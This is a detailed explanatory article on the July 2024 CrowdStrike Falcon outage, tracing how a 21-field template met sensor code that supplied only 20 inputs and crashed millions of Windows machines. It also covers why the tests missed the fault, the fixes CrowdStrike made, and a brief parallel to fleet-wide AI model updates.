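# The July 2024 CrowdStrike outage and the parallel with AI updates

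## What is CrowdStrike Falcon, and what happened on 19 July 2024?

The CrowdStrike outage was a worldwide failure of Windows computers that began on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sent a routine update to Falcon, the security program its customers run on their machines. About 8.5 million of those machines crashed to the blue screen that Windows displays after a fatal error. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals postponed procedures and some emergency call centres stopped working. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, called the event "potentially one of the largest IT outages in history" in *Cyber Resiliency* (2024).

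The cause was an error, not an attack. The update was a small file of detection settings that had passed the company's checks, and CrowdStrike sent out files like it ten or twelve times a day. Companies that run AI services can also change a model, or its standing instructions, for a very large number of users at once, so how this file got out and why it did so much damage are relevant outside the security business too.

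### What endpoint security software does

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), in *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024), classes Falcon as an endpoint detection and response platform. An endpoint is a machine that people or services use to do their work, such as a laptop, desktop computer or server. Besides scanning files for known viruses, a product of this type records what programs on the machine do, looks for patterns of behaviour that suggest an intruder, and can immediately stop a program or block a file.

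Falcon consists of a sensor, which is a program on each protected machine, and CrowdStrike's cloud, where the company's analysts study new attacks and write new detections. The sensor communicates regularly with the cloud. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, described this arrangement to Congress at a hearing on 24 September 2024, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025). Meyers argued that an attack on one customer leads to a defence for all of them, because what CrowdStrike learns from one machine soon reaches the others. This requires a fast channel from the company to every sensor, and CrowdStrike sent the faulty file through the same channel.

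CrowdStrike's customers were mostly large organisations. As of April 2024 they included 298 of the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue) and 43 of the 50 US states. Representative Eric Swalwell put CrowdStrike's share of the endpoint security market at 17.7%, the largest of any vendor.

### Why part of it runs in the kernel

Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages the hardware, the memory and every other program. Ordinary programs, such as browsers, run outside the kernel in user mode. If one fails, Windows closes it and the rest of the machine keeps running. An unhandled fault in kernel code stops the whole machine because there is no layer beneath the kernel to catch it.

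Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security companies accept this risk. A driver, a piece of code that extends the kernel, can monitor the whole system. Windows notifies it when a program starts or a file changes, and the driver can block an action before it takes effect. Some work, such as inspecting heavy network traffic, may run faster in the kernel. A kernel driver is also harder to disable, even for an intruder with administrator rights. Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that one criminal group, Scattered Spider, regularly gains access to the kernel to disable security tools.

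Security products also need to load early, because some malicious programs load while the machine is still starting up, before Windows runs any ordinary program, and a product that loaded later would miss them. Windows lets approved anti-malware drivers load early in the boot for this reason, and CrowdStrike uses this facility. But such a driver can also crash during startup, which made many machines hard to repair after 19 July.

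People disagree about how much of a security product needs to be in the kernel. Meyers called the kernel the most effective place for visibility, enforcement and protection against tampering, and said Windows would be very difficult to secure without access to it. Microsoft agrees that some kernel code is useful, but recommends limiting it to the minimum needed to collect data and enforce decisions. The product would handle updates and read content files in user mode, where a failure is recoverable. Falcon read the faulty file in the kernel. Microsoft's design still keeps a kernel driver and only moves work out of it, so the two positions are closer than they sound. Microsoft has since gone further and scheduled a private preview for July 2025 of a platform that lets security products run outside the kernel, with CrowdStrike among the companies taking part, according to CRN's *Microsoft Windows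 Security, Resiliency Updates*.

### Code and data

CrowdStrike ships both code and data to its customers' machines, and before the outage it handled them very differently.

A sensor release is a new version of the program's code. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes a release process that starts with automated and manual tests, followed by a trial on the company's own machines, then release to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could install the newest version or stay one or two versions behind. These releases also include the AI models that run on customers' machines.

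Rapid Response Content is data that gives the sensor new patterns to look for without changing the sensor's code. CrowdStrike can therefore respond to a new method of attack within hours instead of waiting for the next sensor release. Meyers said that threats change "sometimes minute by minute" and that there were 10 to 12 updates a day. The 19 July update was Rapid Response Content. It contained no AI model, and when the committee's chairman asked whether an AI system had decided to send it, Meyers said no.

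Rapid Response Content is configuration data, not code or a kernel driver, as CrowdStrike noted in its preliminary review. But the data determines what the kernel code looks for and which values it reads, so a bad data file can crash a machine just as bad code can. CrowdStrike appears to have accepted this in practice, since Meyers told the committee that the company now treats these updates as code when it tests and releases them.

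### From blank form to detection

The relevant parts of the system are easiest to understand as a printed form and its filled-in copies. CrowdStrike uses the same comparison in a glossary for general readers, describing Template Types as "pre-made forms".

A Template Type is like a blank form that fixes which input fields a given kind of detection can use. CrowdStrike's programmers compile it into the sensor, so adding a field requires a new sensor release. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a separate file of definitions records how many fields each Template Type has, what sort of data belongs in each, and which file will carry the completed forms. Because the Template Type and its definition are separate, they may not match unless somebody checks.

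A Template Instance is one filled-in copy of the template. A detection engineer enters a matching criterion for each field, usually a pattern that text must fit. Suppose a hacking tool always uses a certain kind of name for its named pipes, which are channels that Windows programs use to pass data to one another. The engineer could write a pattern for such names in one field and narrow the match with criteria in others. If a field does not matter, the engineer enters a wildcard, which accepts any value.

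CrowdStrike sends the filled-in copies in channel files. Each channel file has a number and belongs to one Template Type, and number 291 carries the copies for named pipes. The sensor stores these files on disk, in a folder for drivers, under names that end in ".sys". That ending normally marks a driver, but CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024) states that channel files are not drivers.

Before CrowdStrike sends out a content update, a program in its cloud called the Content Validator checks that each filled-in template in the update matches that template's entry in the definitions file.

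The Content Interpreter is the part of the sensor's code that reads the channel file. When a program on the machine opens a named pipe, Windows notifies CrowdStrike's driver. The driver combines the notification with other information about the system to prepare a list of input values, which should contain one for every field on the form. The Content Interpreter compares these values with the criteria in each Template Instance. If a field's criterion is a wildcard, there is nothing to compare, and in this incident the interpreter did not read that field's input. The result goes to the sensor's detection engine, which can record the event, raise an alert or block the activity, depending on the customer's settings.

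### The events of 2024

The form for named pipes, which CrowdStrike calls the InterProcessCommunication (IPC) Template Type, was less than five months old when the outage happened. CrowdStrike built it to detect attacks that abuse named pipes and similar means of communication between programs. The dates below come from CrowdStrike's own reviews.

| Date in 2024 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
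| 28 February | CrowdStrike makes sensor version 7.11 available to all customers. It contains the new Template Type. |
| 5 March | The Template Type passes a stress test on a range of operating systems and workloads. CrowdStrike releases the first Template Instance the same day, in channel file 291. |
| 8 to 24 April | CrowdStrike releases three more Template Instances. All of them work as expected. |
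| 19 July, 04:09 | CrowdStrike releases two more Template Instances in a new version of channel file 291, and machines that receive it begin to crash. |
| 19 July, 05:27 | CrowdStrike reverts the update. |

The faulty code had therefore been on customers' machines since they installed version 7.11, through four successful content releases. Engineers call a fault that does nothing until a particular input or event triggers it a latent defect. The new content had the ordinary purpose of helping Falcon catch command-and-control software, which attackers use to send orders to machines they have broken into. CrowdStrike had seen this software open named pipes of a recognisable kind.

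CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC, which was just after midnight in New York, a little after five in the morning in London and early afternoon in Sydney. It was still Thursday evening on the west coast of the United States, so some American reports give the date as 18 July. CrowdStrike reversed the update 78 minutes later. This protected machines that had not yet received the file but did not repair those that had already crashed, many of which had to be fixed by hand.

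A Windows machine was at risk if it ran sensor version 7.11 or later and downloaded the new file between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC. A laptop that was off throughout that period was safe. Mac and Linux machines were not affected because CrowdStrike's sensors for those systems do not use channel file 291.

The figure of 8.5 million comes from Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), a post published the day after the crash. Microsoft described it as an estimate, equal to less than one percent of all Windows machines, but did not explain its method. The figure is not simply a tally of the crash reports Microsoft received, because those come only from a sample of customers who have agreed to send them. Microsoft later wrote that the machines behind such reports were a subset of the number affected. No better count has replaced the estimate, and members of Congress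 used it at the September hearing. The percentage is a poor measure of the disruption because the affected machines belonged disproportionately to organisations that run critical services.

The Falcon update caused the crashes, although it was reasonable in the first hours to suspect an attack. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, had a separate outage the day before, as CRS noted, which made it harder to tell what had failed and whose fault it was. By 11:30 on Friday morning, Washington time, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had issued an alert, *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024), which attributed the crashes to the update and ruled out malicious activity. Microsoft's engineers independently examined crash reports and located the fault in CrowdStrike's driver, and Meyers told the committee that "this was a CrowdStrike issue". Criminals exploited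 the confusion after the outage with phishing emails and a malicious file aimed at CrowdStrike's customers in Latin America.

CrowdStrike found in its root cause analysis that the definition of the named-pipe form listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. One of the two Template Instances released on 19 July was the first to set a criterion other than a wildcard for field 21. When the Content Interpreter tried to check that field, it read past the end of the 20 values into memory that held no valid input, and Windows crashed.

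## How did a missing twenty-first input crash Windows?

CrowdStrike's definitions file specified 21 fields, but the sensor's integration code supplied only 20 values. That code gathers the values from the machine and passes them to the Content Interpreter.

### Two counts of the same inputs

The people who write detections fill in Template Instances on an editing screen and do not work on the sensor's code. The definitions file determines which fields the screen shows. An engineer who opened the named-pipe form would have seen 21 fields and could reasonably have used them all, but the sensor's C++ code still built a list of only 20 inputs. ERNW's *CrowdStrike* (2024), a review by a German security firm, infers that a programmer had typed the number 20 into the code instead of having the code take it from the definition. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis does not explain how the counts came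 to differ or what field 21 was for.

The sensor did not supply the twenty-first input. Inputs are facts about the machine, such as the name of a pipe that a program has just opened, and only the sensor can provide them. A channel file contains criteria, not inputs. Short accounts of the outage tend to describe this differently. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) says that the sensor "expected 20 input fields, while the update provided 21 input fields", which suggests that the file had one item too many.

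A file with 21 fields was not enough by itself to crash a sensor. The Template Instances that CrowdStrike released on 5 March and in April also had 21 fields, with a wildcard in the last one, and they worked. When CrowdStrike repaired the sensor, it kept the 21 fields and made the code supply 21 values.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "expected", which CrowdStrike used for both numbers, even in the full analysis. The interpreter expected 20 values, while the definition, a different part of the system, expected 21.

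### The same code with a wildcard and with a pattern

CrowdStrike has not published the sensor's source code. In simplified form, the relevant part might look like this:

```
inputs = [p0, p1, ..., p19]           # the sensor supplies 20 pointers
function field_matches(field, criterion):
    if criterion == WILDCARD:
        return true                   # nobody reads the input
    p = inputs[field - 1]             # no check that this entry exists
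    if p == NULL:
        return false
    return matches(text_at(p), criterion)
field_matches(21, WILDCARD)           # before 19 July: returns true
field_matches(21, "some pattern")     # 19 July: crashes
```

The last two lines call the same function with different criteria. The function returns before reading the list if the criterion is a wildcard, but if it is a pattern, the function fetches the pointer for field 21. That would be entry 20, because the numbering starts at zero, but the list ends at entry 19. C++ does not check by default whether an entry exists, so the compiled code multiplies the entry number by the size of an entry, adds the result to the list's starting address, and reads whatever is there.

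The real interpreter does more than this, but it is also fairly simple. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) describes it as a fixed sequence of string-matching steps that cannot allocate memory or change its own instructions.

The new file did no harm until something on the machine used a named pipe. Windows software does this routinely, so it soon happened on machines whose sensors had the new file. Microsoft found that CrowdStrike's driver, csagent.sys, was registered as a file system filter, a kind of driver that Windows can notify about activity on named pipes as well as files.

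Each machine had also verified the file before using it. *Analysis Notes on CrowdStrike’s Library Loading and Rapid Upgrade Mechanism*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, traces how the sensor loads channel files. A service in user mode opens the file, compares its header with its name, computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the contents), then passes the rules to the driver. A correct hash shows that the file is the one CrowdStrike sent, but not that its rules are safe to interpret.

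### The crash dump

When Windows crashes, it can save the processor's state and part of memory in a file called a crash dump. CrowdStrike published extracts from one it considered representative, and they are detailed enough to trace the fault to a single memory address.

Debuggers print addresses in hexadecimal, or base 16, where the letters a to f stand for 10 to 15. The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number, so 0x14 is 16 + 4, or 20.

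The list of inputs in this dump starts at address `ffffae035f57f280`. Its entries are pointers, which are numbers that give the address of something else. Each pointer is 8 bytes long and leads to a string record. The record contains the length of a piece of text and the address of the buffer that holds the text. The channel file had directed the interpreter to entry 0x14, so the processor calculated:

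- 20 entries × 8 bytes = 160 bytes, or 0xa0
- `ffffae035f57f280` + 0xa0 = `ffffae035f57f320`

| Entry | Address of the entry | Value at that address |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `ffffae035f57f280` | `ffffae035f57f320` |
| 1 | `ffffae035f57f288` | `ffffae035f57f330` |
| 2 to 18 | 8 bytes apart | valid pointers, rising by 16 bytes each time |
| 19 | `ffffae035f57f318` | `ffffae035f57f450` |
| 20 (past the end) | `ffffae035f57f320` | `ffffd6030000006a` |

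The sensor read past the end of the list and fetched 8 bytes from address `ffffae035f57f320`. That address was valid memory, so the read succeeded. The sensor then treated those 8 bytes as a pointer and tried to read a string record at `ffffd6030000006a`. Windows had no memory mapped there, so the second read crashed the machine.

### Where the bad pointer came from

CrowdStrike said only that the 21st value does not point to valid memory. The value probably came from the first string record. In the dump, the first pointer in the list is `ffffae035f57f320`, which is also the address just after the list. The first string record therefore begins where the 21st pointer would have been, so the sensor would have read the start of that record as a pointer.

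A record begins with a length. The instruction that crashed reads it as a 4-byte number, and the code takes the buffer's address from 8 bytes into the record. That leaves 4 bytes in between, which are probably unused padding. Intel and AMD processors store the low-order part of a number first, so the value splits up as follows:

- The first 4 bytes are `0000006a`, or 106, which would be the length of the first piece of text.
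- The next 4 bytes are `ffffd603`, which would be left over from whatever occupied the space before.

The leftover half looks like part of an old pointer. Several other, genuine addresses in the dump also begin with `ffffd603`, such as `ffffd603f208200c`. The list and the records were on the stack, an area of memory that successive functions reuse, so old data often remains there. The sensor would have written the length over the lower half of an old pointer and left the upper half in place.

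This account is an inference from the published dump. CrowdStrike has not confirmed it, and no independent analysis appears to state it outright. Someone with the complete dump could test it by checking whether the first record's buffer contains 106 bytes of text.

Other crashes do fit it. Microsoft's dump shows the same instruction and the same entry number, with a different bad pointer. Tavis Ormandy (2024), a vulnerability researcher at Google, discussed two more in a thread the day after the outage. One came from a widely shared post, the other from the security researcher Patrick Wardle.

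| Crash | Bad pointer | Lower half as a decimal number |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's dump | `ffffd6030000006a` | 106 |
| Microsoft's dump | `ffff840500000074` | 116 |
| Widely shared post | `9c`, with zeros before it | 156 |
| Wardle | begins `ffff9c8e`, ends `0000008a` | 138 |

(Ormandy's thread gives Wardle's address with one digit too many, presumably a typo.) In every case the lower half is a small number that could be the length of a short text. In Microsoft's dump, the upper half again matches real addresses from the same machine. All four lower halves are also even, as they would be if the text used two bytes per character, which is usual in Windows. This is only weak support, because four even numbers would occur by chance about one time in sixteen.

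Ormandy saw at the time that the driver was reading pointers from a table and that some were invalid. He suggested that an error in parsing the configuration file had left some entries uninitialised. CrowdStrike's dump shows instead that all 20 entries in the table were valid and the bad value lay beyond them. But if the inference above is correct, Ormandy was right that the invalid pointer was leftover data, and that this might explain why testing had not caught the problem.

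It would also explain why the fault crashed machines so reliably. The sensor would have read a text length joined to old data every time, and that combination will rarely be an address that Windows has mapped. A read past the end of a list often picks up a harmless value instead, and the program carries on with a wrong answer.

### Why the null check did not help

The driver tested the pointer before using it. Programmers conventionally set a pointer to zero, or null, when it has nothing to point to, and the instructions just before the crash skip the read if the pointer is null. But `ffffd6030000006a` is not zero, so it passed the test. Antiy found the same instructions in the driver and noted that the code doesn't otherwise check whether the address is valid.

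The widely shared post had blamed a null pointer. Its author argued that the program had tried to read a field 156 bytes past address zero, which would give 0x9c. Ormandy tested this by compiling a small program with that mistake, but the compiler produced a different instruction from the one in the crash. He then found the relevant version of the driver and saw that it checked for null immediately before the read, which ruled the theory out.

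The code needed to compare the entry number with the length of the list before fetching the entry. A better null check would not have solved the problem, because by the time the code had a pointer to check, it had already read the wrong memory.

### Why Windows could not recover

Windows programs can guard a risky operation with a "try/except" block, which contains instructions to follow if the operation fails. ERNW said CrowdStrike should at least have wrapped its interpreter in such blocks, which the Windows kernel supports, but they would not have prevented the crashes recorded in the two published dumps.

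The processor translates every address that a program uses into a location in physical memory, using tables that Windows maintains. If the tables have no usable entry for an address, the processor raises a page fault, which Windows handles. Often the fault is routine, because the data is on disk and Windows only needs to fetch it. In this crash there was no data to fetch, so Windows stopped with code 0x50. According to Microsoft's *Bug Check 0x50*, a try/except handler cannot protect against this error. The dump gives the fault type as 2, which means the address had no valid entry in the tables.

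OSR, a company that teaches Windows driver debugging, explains that when kernel code follows a bad pointer, the result depends on where the pointer leads. If it leads to memory that ordinary programs use, Windows raises an exception that the code can catch. Drivers need this because faulty or malicious programs pass them bad addresses. If it leads to the kernel's own memory, Windows treats the error as a serious fault and halts the machine without raising an exception. Halting is sensible because, as ERNW itself points out, a damaged kernel that kept running could corrupt the disk.

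Microsoft's documentation suggests a "probe" as protection instead. OSR calls this a half-truth, because the probe functions only check that an address is in the part of memory for ordinary programs. They reject every kernel address, good or bad, so CrowdStrike's driver could not have used them to tell a good string record from a bad one.

The address 0x9c lies outside the kernel's part of memory, so by OSR's account Windows would have raised an exception the driver could catch. ERNW's proposal might therefore have prevented the crash on machines where the leftover bytes happened to be zero.

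An ordinary program with the same bug would have crashed alone, because it has its own address space. In the published dump, the driver failed while running in its own system thread inside the "System" process, so closing the program that had used the pipe would not have helped.

According to ERNW, antivirus products commonly follow Microsoft's recommended design, in which a user-mode service interprets the detection rules. jmmv.dev's *CrowdStrike and Rust* (2024), an essay by a software engineer, describes a problem with this design. If Windows must wait for the service's approval before starting any program, a crashed service can still make the machine unusable, but if Windows carries on without an answer, an attacker can crash the service first and then break in. Even so, a machine that keeps running without one of its security services is usually easier to repair than one that crashes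 on every restart.

### What CrowdStrike changed in the code

CrowdStrike first patched the tool that builds the sensor so that it compares the number of inputs each Template Type supplies with the number in its definition. Engineers wrote the patch on 19 July, and it went into use on 27 July. This check would have exposed the mismatch in February, before any customer received the code. The engineers also ran the check on every other Template Type on every platform and found no other wrong counts.

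On 25 July CrowdStrike added a bounds check to the function that fetches input strings. In terms of the pseudocode above, the function now tests whether entry 20 exists before it reads `inputs[20]`. A second check compares the size of the input list with the number of inputs the content requires. CrowdStrike also corrected the count in the code from 20 to 21.

The bounds check alone would stop a criterion in field 21 from crashing the sensor, but the sensor would still have no value to compare with it, so the detection could not work as intended. Correcting the count would make this form work, but without the bounds check, a similar mistake in a later form could crash machines again.

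Customers needed a new version of the sensor to get the repaired code. CrowdStrike prepared corrected versions of every Windows sensor release from 7.11 onwards and planned to make them available to all customers by 9 August. In the meantime, it changed the Content Validator to accept only a wildcard in field 21, which protected machines still supplying 20 values.

ERNW found these repairs too narrow. It argues that the real weakness is that the kernel driver interprets detection rules at all, and that the only full solution is to move the interpreter into user mode, though it concedes that this would take time and might affect performance. The objection is fair for the bounds check, which CrowdStrike described only for channel file 291. The check in the build tool covers every Template Type, but it looks for only one kind of mistake. CrowdStrike also fuzz tested the Template Type involved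 in the crash, feeding the code large numbers of malformed inputs to see what broke, and said it was extending this testing to other parts of the sensor that handle Rapid Response Content.

### Would a memory-safe language have prevented the outage?

Soon after the outage, some programmers argued that it would not have happened if CrowdStrike had written the sensor in Rust. Rust is a memory-safe language, so ordinary Rust code cannot read past the end of a list. In C++, the programmer has to prevent such reads. A post on jmmv.dev accepts that Rust would have prevented this bug, but argues that a different kind of error would have caused an outage sooner or later. Kernel code can also make a machine unusable if it waits forever for a lock or has a mistake in the code that opens files.

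A more direct problem with the claim is how Rust prevents an invalid read. It checks the entry number first, and if the check fails, the usual form of list access triggers a "panic", which deliberately stops the program. In a kernel driver, a panic can stop the machine.

This has since happened in Windows itself, in a part of the kernel's graphics code that Microsoft had rewritten in Rust. Check Point Research found the crash in January 2025 and describes it in *Denial of Fuzzing* (2025). Its researchers were testing ordinary graphics software with altered image files when the whole computer went down. The crash at first appeared only after days of testing, but they narrowed it to a run of about 30 minutes and some 380,000 altered files. The file responsible contained a drawing record that declared 4 points but held 17. When the kernel processed the resulting shape, it tried to use a list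 entry that did not exist. Rust's check caught the error, and Windows showed a blue screen.

Microsoft considered this correct behaviour and told Check Point that the panic had resulted in a blue screen "as expected". It rated the problem as moderate and fixed it in an update first released on 28 May 2025. Check Point Research disagreed, arguing that a failed safety check should not bring down the system, and compared the behaviour to a burglar alarm blowing up the house.

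So a direct translation of CrowdStrike's code into Rust could easily have produced the same blue screens on 19 July. Rust offers another way to read a list, which returns either the entry or an explicit signal that there is none, and the programmer must then decide what to do in each case. Code written this way would probably not have crashed. But C++ programmers can write an equivalent check, and CrowdStrike did so within a week. Rust's advantage is that it makes the check harder to omit, but the programmer still chooses whether the code recovers or stops when an entry is missing.

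Rust also would not have revealed the mismatch earlier. The definitions file specified 21 inputs and the code supplied 20, and a compiler does not compare the two unless somebody sets up the build to do it. The tests would still have passed, because they used wildcards in field 21 and never reached the faulty read.

The case for memory safety is stronger in security. According to jmmv.dev, Rust would help most against a malicious channel file that exploits a memory bug to take control of the kernel. CrowdStrike maintains that this bug could not have been used that way, because the sensor only compares the value it reads with a pattern and never writes to memory as a result. It says two outside security firms also examined the question.

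CrowdStrike's *Dealing with Out-of-memory Conditions in Rust* (2021) reported that the company's engineers had already added some Rust code to Falcon and were calling it from C++. They had little trouble connecting the two languages but had difficulty with how Rust behaves when a machine runs out of memory. Converting the kernel driver to Rust would have been a larger project. According to *Bob and Alice in Kernel Land*, writing Windows drivers in Rust was still at an early stage, and outside companies had little incentive to make the effort.

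## Why did testing and validation pass the update?

Since February 2024, the sensor had supplied 20 values for a form with 21 fields. CrowdStrike missed the mismatch because none of its tests, checks or earlier releases made a sensor read field 21. Its engineers had compiled the code, run automated tests, put the driver through Microsoft's certification, stress tested the new form, run cloud checks on every piece of content and released four Template Instances that worked.

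### What each check looked at

The compiler accepted a list of 20 inputs because it was valid C++, and CrowdStrike's build tool did not yet compare the code with the definitions file.

Engineers then tested the form by hand and with automated tests. According to CrowdStrike, they concentrated on whether data about named pipes passed through the form correctly and triggered the right alerts. The automated tests ran 12 fixed cases, meant to represent normal use, on every supported version of Windows. Software generated the activity for these tests, but people chose the criteria in the test channel file by hand, and they put a wildcard in field 21 of every Template Instance. Because of the wildcard, the sensor never tried to read a twenty-first value, and the alerts were correct. CrowdStrike ran the cases during development and again for release builds, but both runs used the same criteria,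 so the second could not find what the first had missed.

CrowdStrike also submits each Windows sensor release to Microsoft's Windows Hardware Quality Labs programme, which certifies drivers that pass a standard set of tests. During certification the sensor uses the latest channel files. This probably did not test the new form in version 7.11, because CrowdStrike released that version before it released any Template Instance for named pipes. Any later version would have had such instances to read, but only with a wildcard in field 21. Microsoft certifies the driver, but several times a day CrowdStrike changes the content that the driver reads.

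The computer scientist Alan Woodward told Raconteur, a business magazine, that the update also had a trusted vendor's digital signature and so passed the only check Microsoft made. But a signature, like the hash that each sensor checked, is no evidence that the contents are safe.

The stress test on 5 March was meant to show whether the new form would slow machines down or produce too many detections. CrowdStrike used a Template Instance that matched any possible value, which was a sensible way to create a heavy load because every named pipe that a program opened would count as a match. The easiest way to match everything is to use wildcards, but a wildcard in field 21 meant that the sensor didn't read that input, so the test couldn't reveal that it was missing.

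The Content Validator compared the 19 July Template Instances with the definitions file. Both had 21 fields, so the instances passed. The validator did not test the instances by loading them into a Content Interpreter.

CrowdStrike apparently didn't do this anywhere else before release either. It tested each new Template Type with one Template Instance and relied on the validator for later instances. The Stack, a technology news site, noticed this in the preliminary review and criticised the company for relying on a validator instead of testing how updates behaved on real machines. Delta Air Lines later similarly argued in its lawsuit that a test on a single computer would have exposed the fault. That is very likely true if the computer had version 7.11 or later and something on it opened a named pipe.

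### Why so many checks missed the same fault

The validator took the number of fields from the definitions file and never ran the sensor. The functional tests and the stress test did run the sensor, but with a wildcard in field 21. To find the fault, CrowdStrike had to either compare the definition with the code or run the code with a non-wildcard pattern in that field, and it did neither.

Several checks are much better than one if they miss different faults. If three checks each miss one fault in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one fault in a thousand will get past all three. But more checks of the same kinds would not have caught this fault, because the functional tests and the stress test were certain to miss it, and so was the validator as long as it relied on the definitions file.

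Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents involving software, describes two earlier failures of this sort in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*. In one, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because a file used to calculate its path gave thruster data in English units instead of metric ones. Engineers had tested the software by comparing its output with hand calculations, but these contained the same error. The two sets of figures agreed, just as the new Template Instance agreed with CrowdStrike's definitions file.

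In the other case, also in 1999, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because an engineer had entered a wrong constant in the flight software. A separate group had reviewed the software, but with default values instead of the flight constants. Shortly before launch, engineers noticed odd readings and ran more tests, again with default values. Some of them wrongly believed that the test equipment could not use the real ones. Like CrowdStrike's wildcards, the default values let the tests run without using the part that was broken.

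Leveson also reports that the mistakes separate teams make are less independent than engineers once hoped. Some projects have had several teams write the same program and then used the answer that most versions gave. This works well if the versions fail independently, but experiments have shown that they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

### Two million combinations, or 21 tests

If each of the 21 fields can hold either a wildcard or a specific pattern, there are 2^21 (2,097,152) possible combinations, half of which have a pattern in field 21. Testing every combination would take a long time and would be unnecessary.

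All 12 of CrowdStrike's test cases had a wildcard in field 21. If a coin toss had decided whether each case had a wildcard there, the chance of all 12 having one would have been 1 in 4,096. So even a small set of random cases would almost certainly have included one without a wildcard in that field. But CrowdStrike's engineers chose cases to represent expected use, and they may not have expected anyone to use field 21 soon. A hundred more cases chosen the same way could easily have missed the fault too.

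A more systematic plan needs only 21 tests:

- Test 1 has a specific pattern in field 1 and wildcards in the other 20 fields.
- Test 2 has a specific pattern in field 2 and wildcards elsewhere.
- The series continues in this way up to test 21, which has its pattern in field 21.

Test 21 would have crashed a machine running version 7.11. The wildcards prevent another field from rejecting the activity first. CrowdStrike has not said whether its interpreter stops at the first field that does not match. If it does, a single test with patterns in all 21 fields might never reach the last one.

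These tests would still miss a fault that occurs only when two fields hold patterns at once. Testing all 210 pairs of fields is feasible, but there are 1,330 groups of three and far more of larger sizes. The tests also use only one pattern in each field, although an engineer can write any number of them, and another pattern may take so long to evaluate that the machine slows down. If the sensor supplied 21 values in the wrong order, nothing would crash, and the tests would reveal the mistake only if somebody also checked that each alert came from the right activity.

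CrowdStrike also has to test content on every sensor version its customers still run, because content that works on a repaired sensor could crash an unrepaired one. Tests on a simulated sensor could miss the fault. If programmers built the simulation from the definitions file, it would supply 21 values and the content would pass.

*Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing will always have gaps of this kind. It cites a bug in Amazon's DynamoDB database that survived extensive design reviews, code reviews and tests. It recommends formal verification, which means proving mathematically how a program will behave instead of trying it on examples. For the Content Interpreter, an engineer could try to prove that no criterion ever refers to an entry beyond the end of the input list. The proof would have failed at field 21 if the engineer had taken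 the list's length from the sensor's code. If the engineer had used the length in the definitions file, the proof would have succeeded and the sensor would still have crashed.

### The five findings and their fixes

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis lists six findings. The sixth is that CrowdStrike should have released the content in stages, which would have limited the number of crashes. The other five concern the code and the checks on it. The last column of the table shows whether each fix alone, made in time, would have prevented the crash.

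| Finding | Fix | Would this fix alone have prevented the crash? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The build tool did not check the number of inputs. | The tool now compares the number in the code with the number in the definition. | Yes. CrowdStrike would have found the mismatch before it released version 7.11. |
| 2. The Content Interpreter did not check that an input existed before reading it. | CrowdStrike added a bounds check and a check on the size of the list. It also made the sensor supply 21 values. | Yes. Either the bounds check or the extra value would have been enough. |
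| 3. The tests of the Template Type used too few kinds of criteria. | Automated tests now use a specific criterion in each field. CrowdStrike requires them for all existing and future Template Types. | Yes, if the tests ran on the real sensor code. |
| 4. The Content Validator assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs. | A new check, due by 19 August 2024, rejects criteria for more fields than the sensor supplies. In the meantime the validator allowed only a wildcard in field 21. | Yes, if the validator has the correct number for each version of the sensor. |
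| 5. CrowdStrike did not test each new Template Instance in the Content Interpreter. | New procedures require a test of every Template Instance before release. | Yes, if the test machine had an affected sensor and something on it opened a named pipe. |

All five answers are yes, so the crash required every one of these gaps. Most of them had been there for months, and the first content with a pattern in field 21 was enough to get through them all. The crash therefore took less bad luck than the number of gaps suggests.

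The fixes differ more in which future faults they would guard against. The bounds check covers more than the build tool's check because it stops any attempt to read past the end of the input list, whether the cause is a wrong count, a damaged file or something unforeseen. A trial of each new Template Instance covers still more because it can reveal a crash with any cause, if the test machines are similar enough to customers' machines.

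CrowdStrike called the fourth finding a "logic error" in the validator, and in its preliminary review a "bug". Neither term explains the problem very well, because the validator correctly found that the content fitted a 21-field form, but the sensor did not match that form. Whether the fix works therefore depends on where the validator now gets the number of inputs it checks against. CrowdStrike says the new check uses the number of inputs actually provided to the interpreter. That is the right comparison, but the root cause analysis does not explain how a program in the cloud obtains that number for every sensor version in use.

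A simpler design would need fewer checks. If the sensor's code took the number and order of its inputs from the definitions file, programmers would not have to enter the number separately and risk getting it wrong. They would still have to write the code that collects each value, and could leave some out, but the build could stop if any field lacked that code.

### Did correct parts fail together?

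CrowdStrike blamed a "confluence" of problems: the mismatch in the number of inputs, the missing bounds check and the lack of a test for a specific criterion in field 21. One could go further and say that each part of the system was correct by itself and only the combination failed. That would roughly match most of the software accidents Leveson studied, in which the components worked as specified but their combined behaviour was disastrous. Making each component more reliable does not prevent such accidents, because the components already do what their designers specified.

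Some parts of CrowdStrike's system worked as specified. The new Template Instance was valid for a Template Type with 21 fields. The Content Validator checked it against the definitions file, which is the validator's job according to the glossary in the root cause analysis. The build tool did not compare those 21 fields with the 20 inputs that the sensor code supplied, but there is no sign that anybody had asked for this check.

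The sensor's code does not fit this explanation well, because it did not follow the definition. CrowdStrike kept the definition's 21 fields and changed the code, which suggests that the error was in the code rather than the definition.

The missing bounds check is stronger evidence against the description. CrowdStrike wrote in its preliminary review that the Content Interpreter was designed to handle exceptions from bad content gracefully, but in this case it could not. The interpreter takes an entry number from a file that can change at any time, so it should confirm that the entry exists, however good the checks elsewhere are. This was a defect in one component, and repairing it would have prevented the crash.

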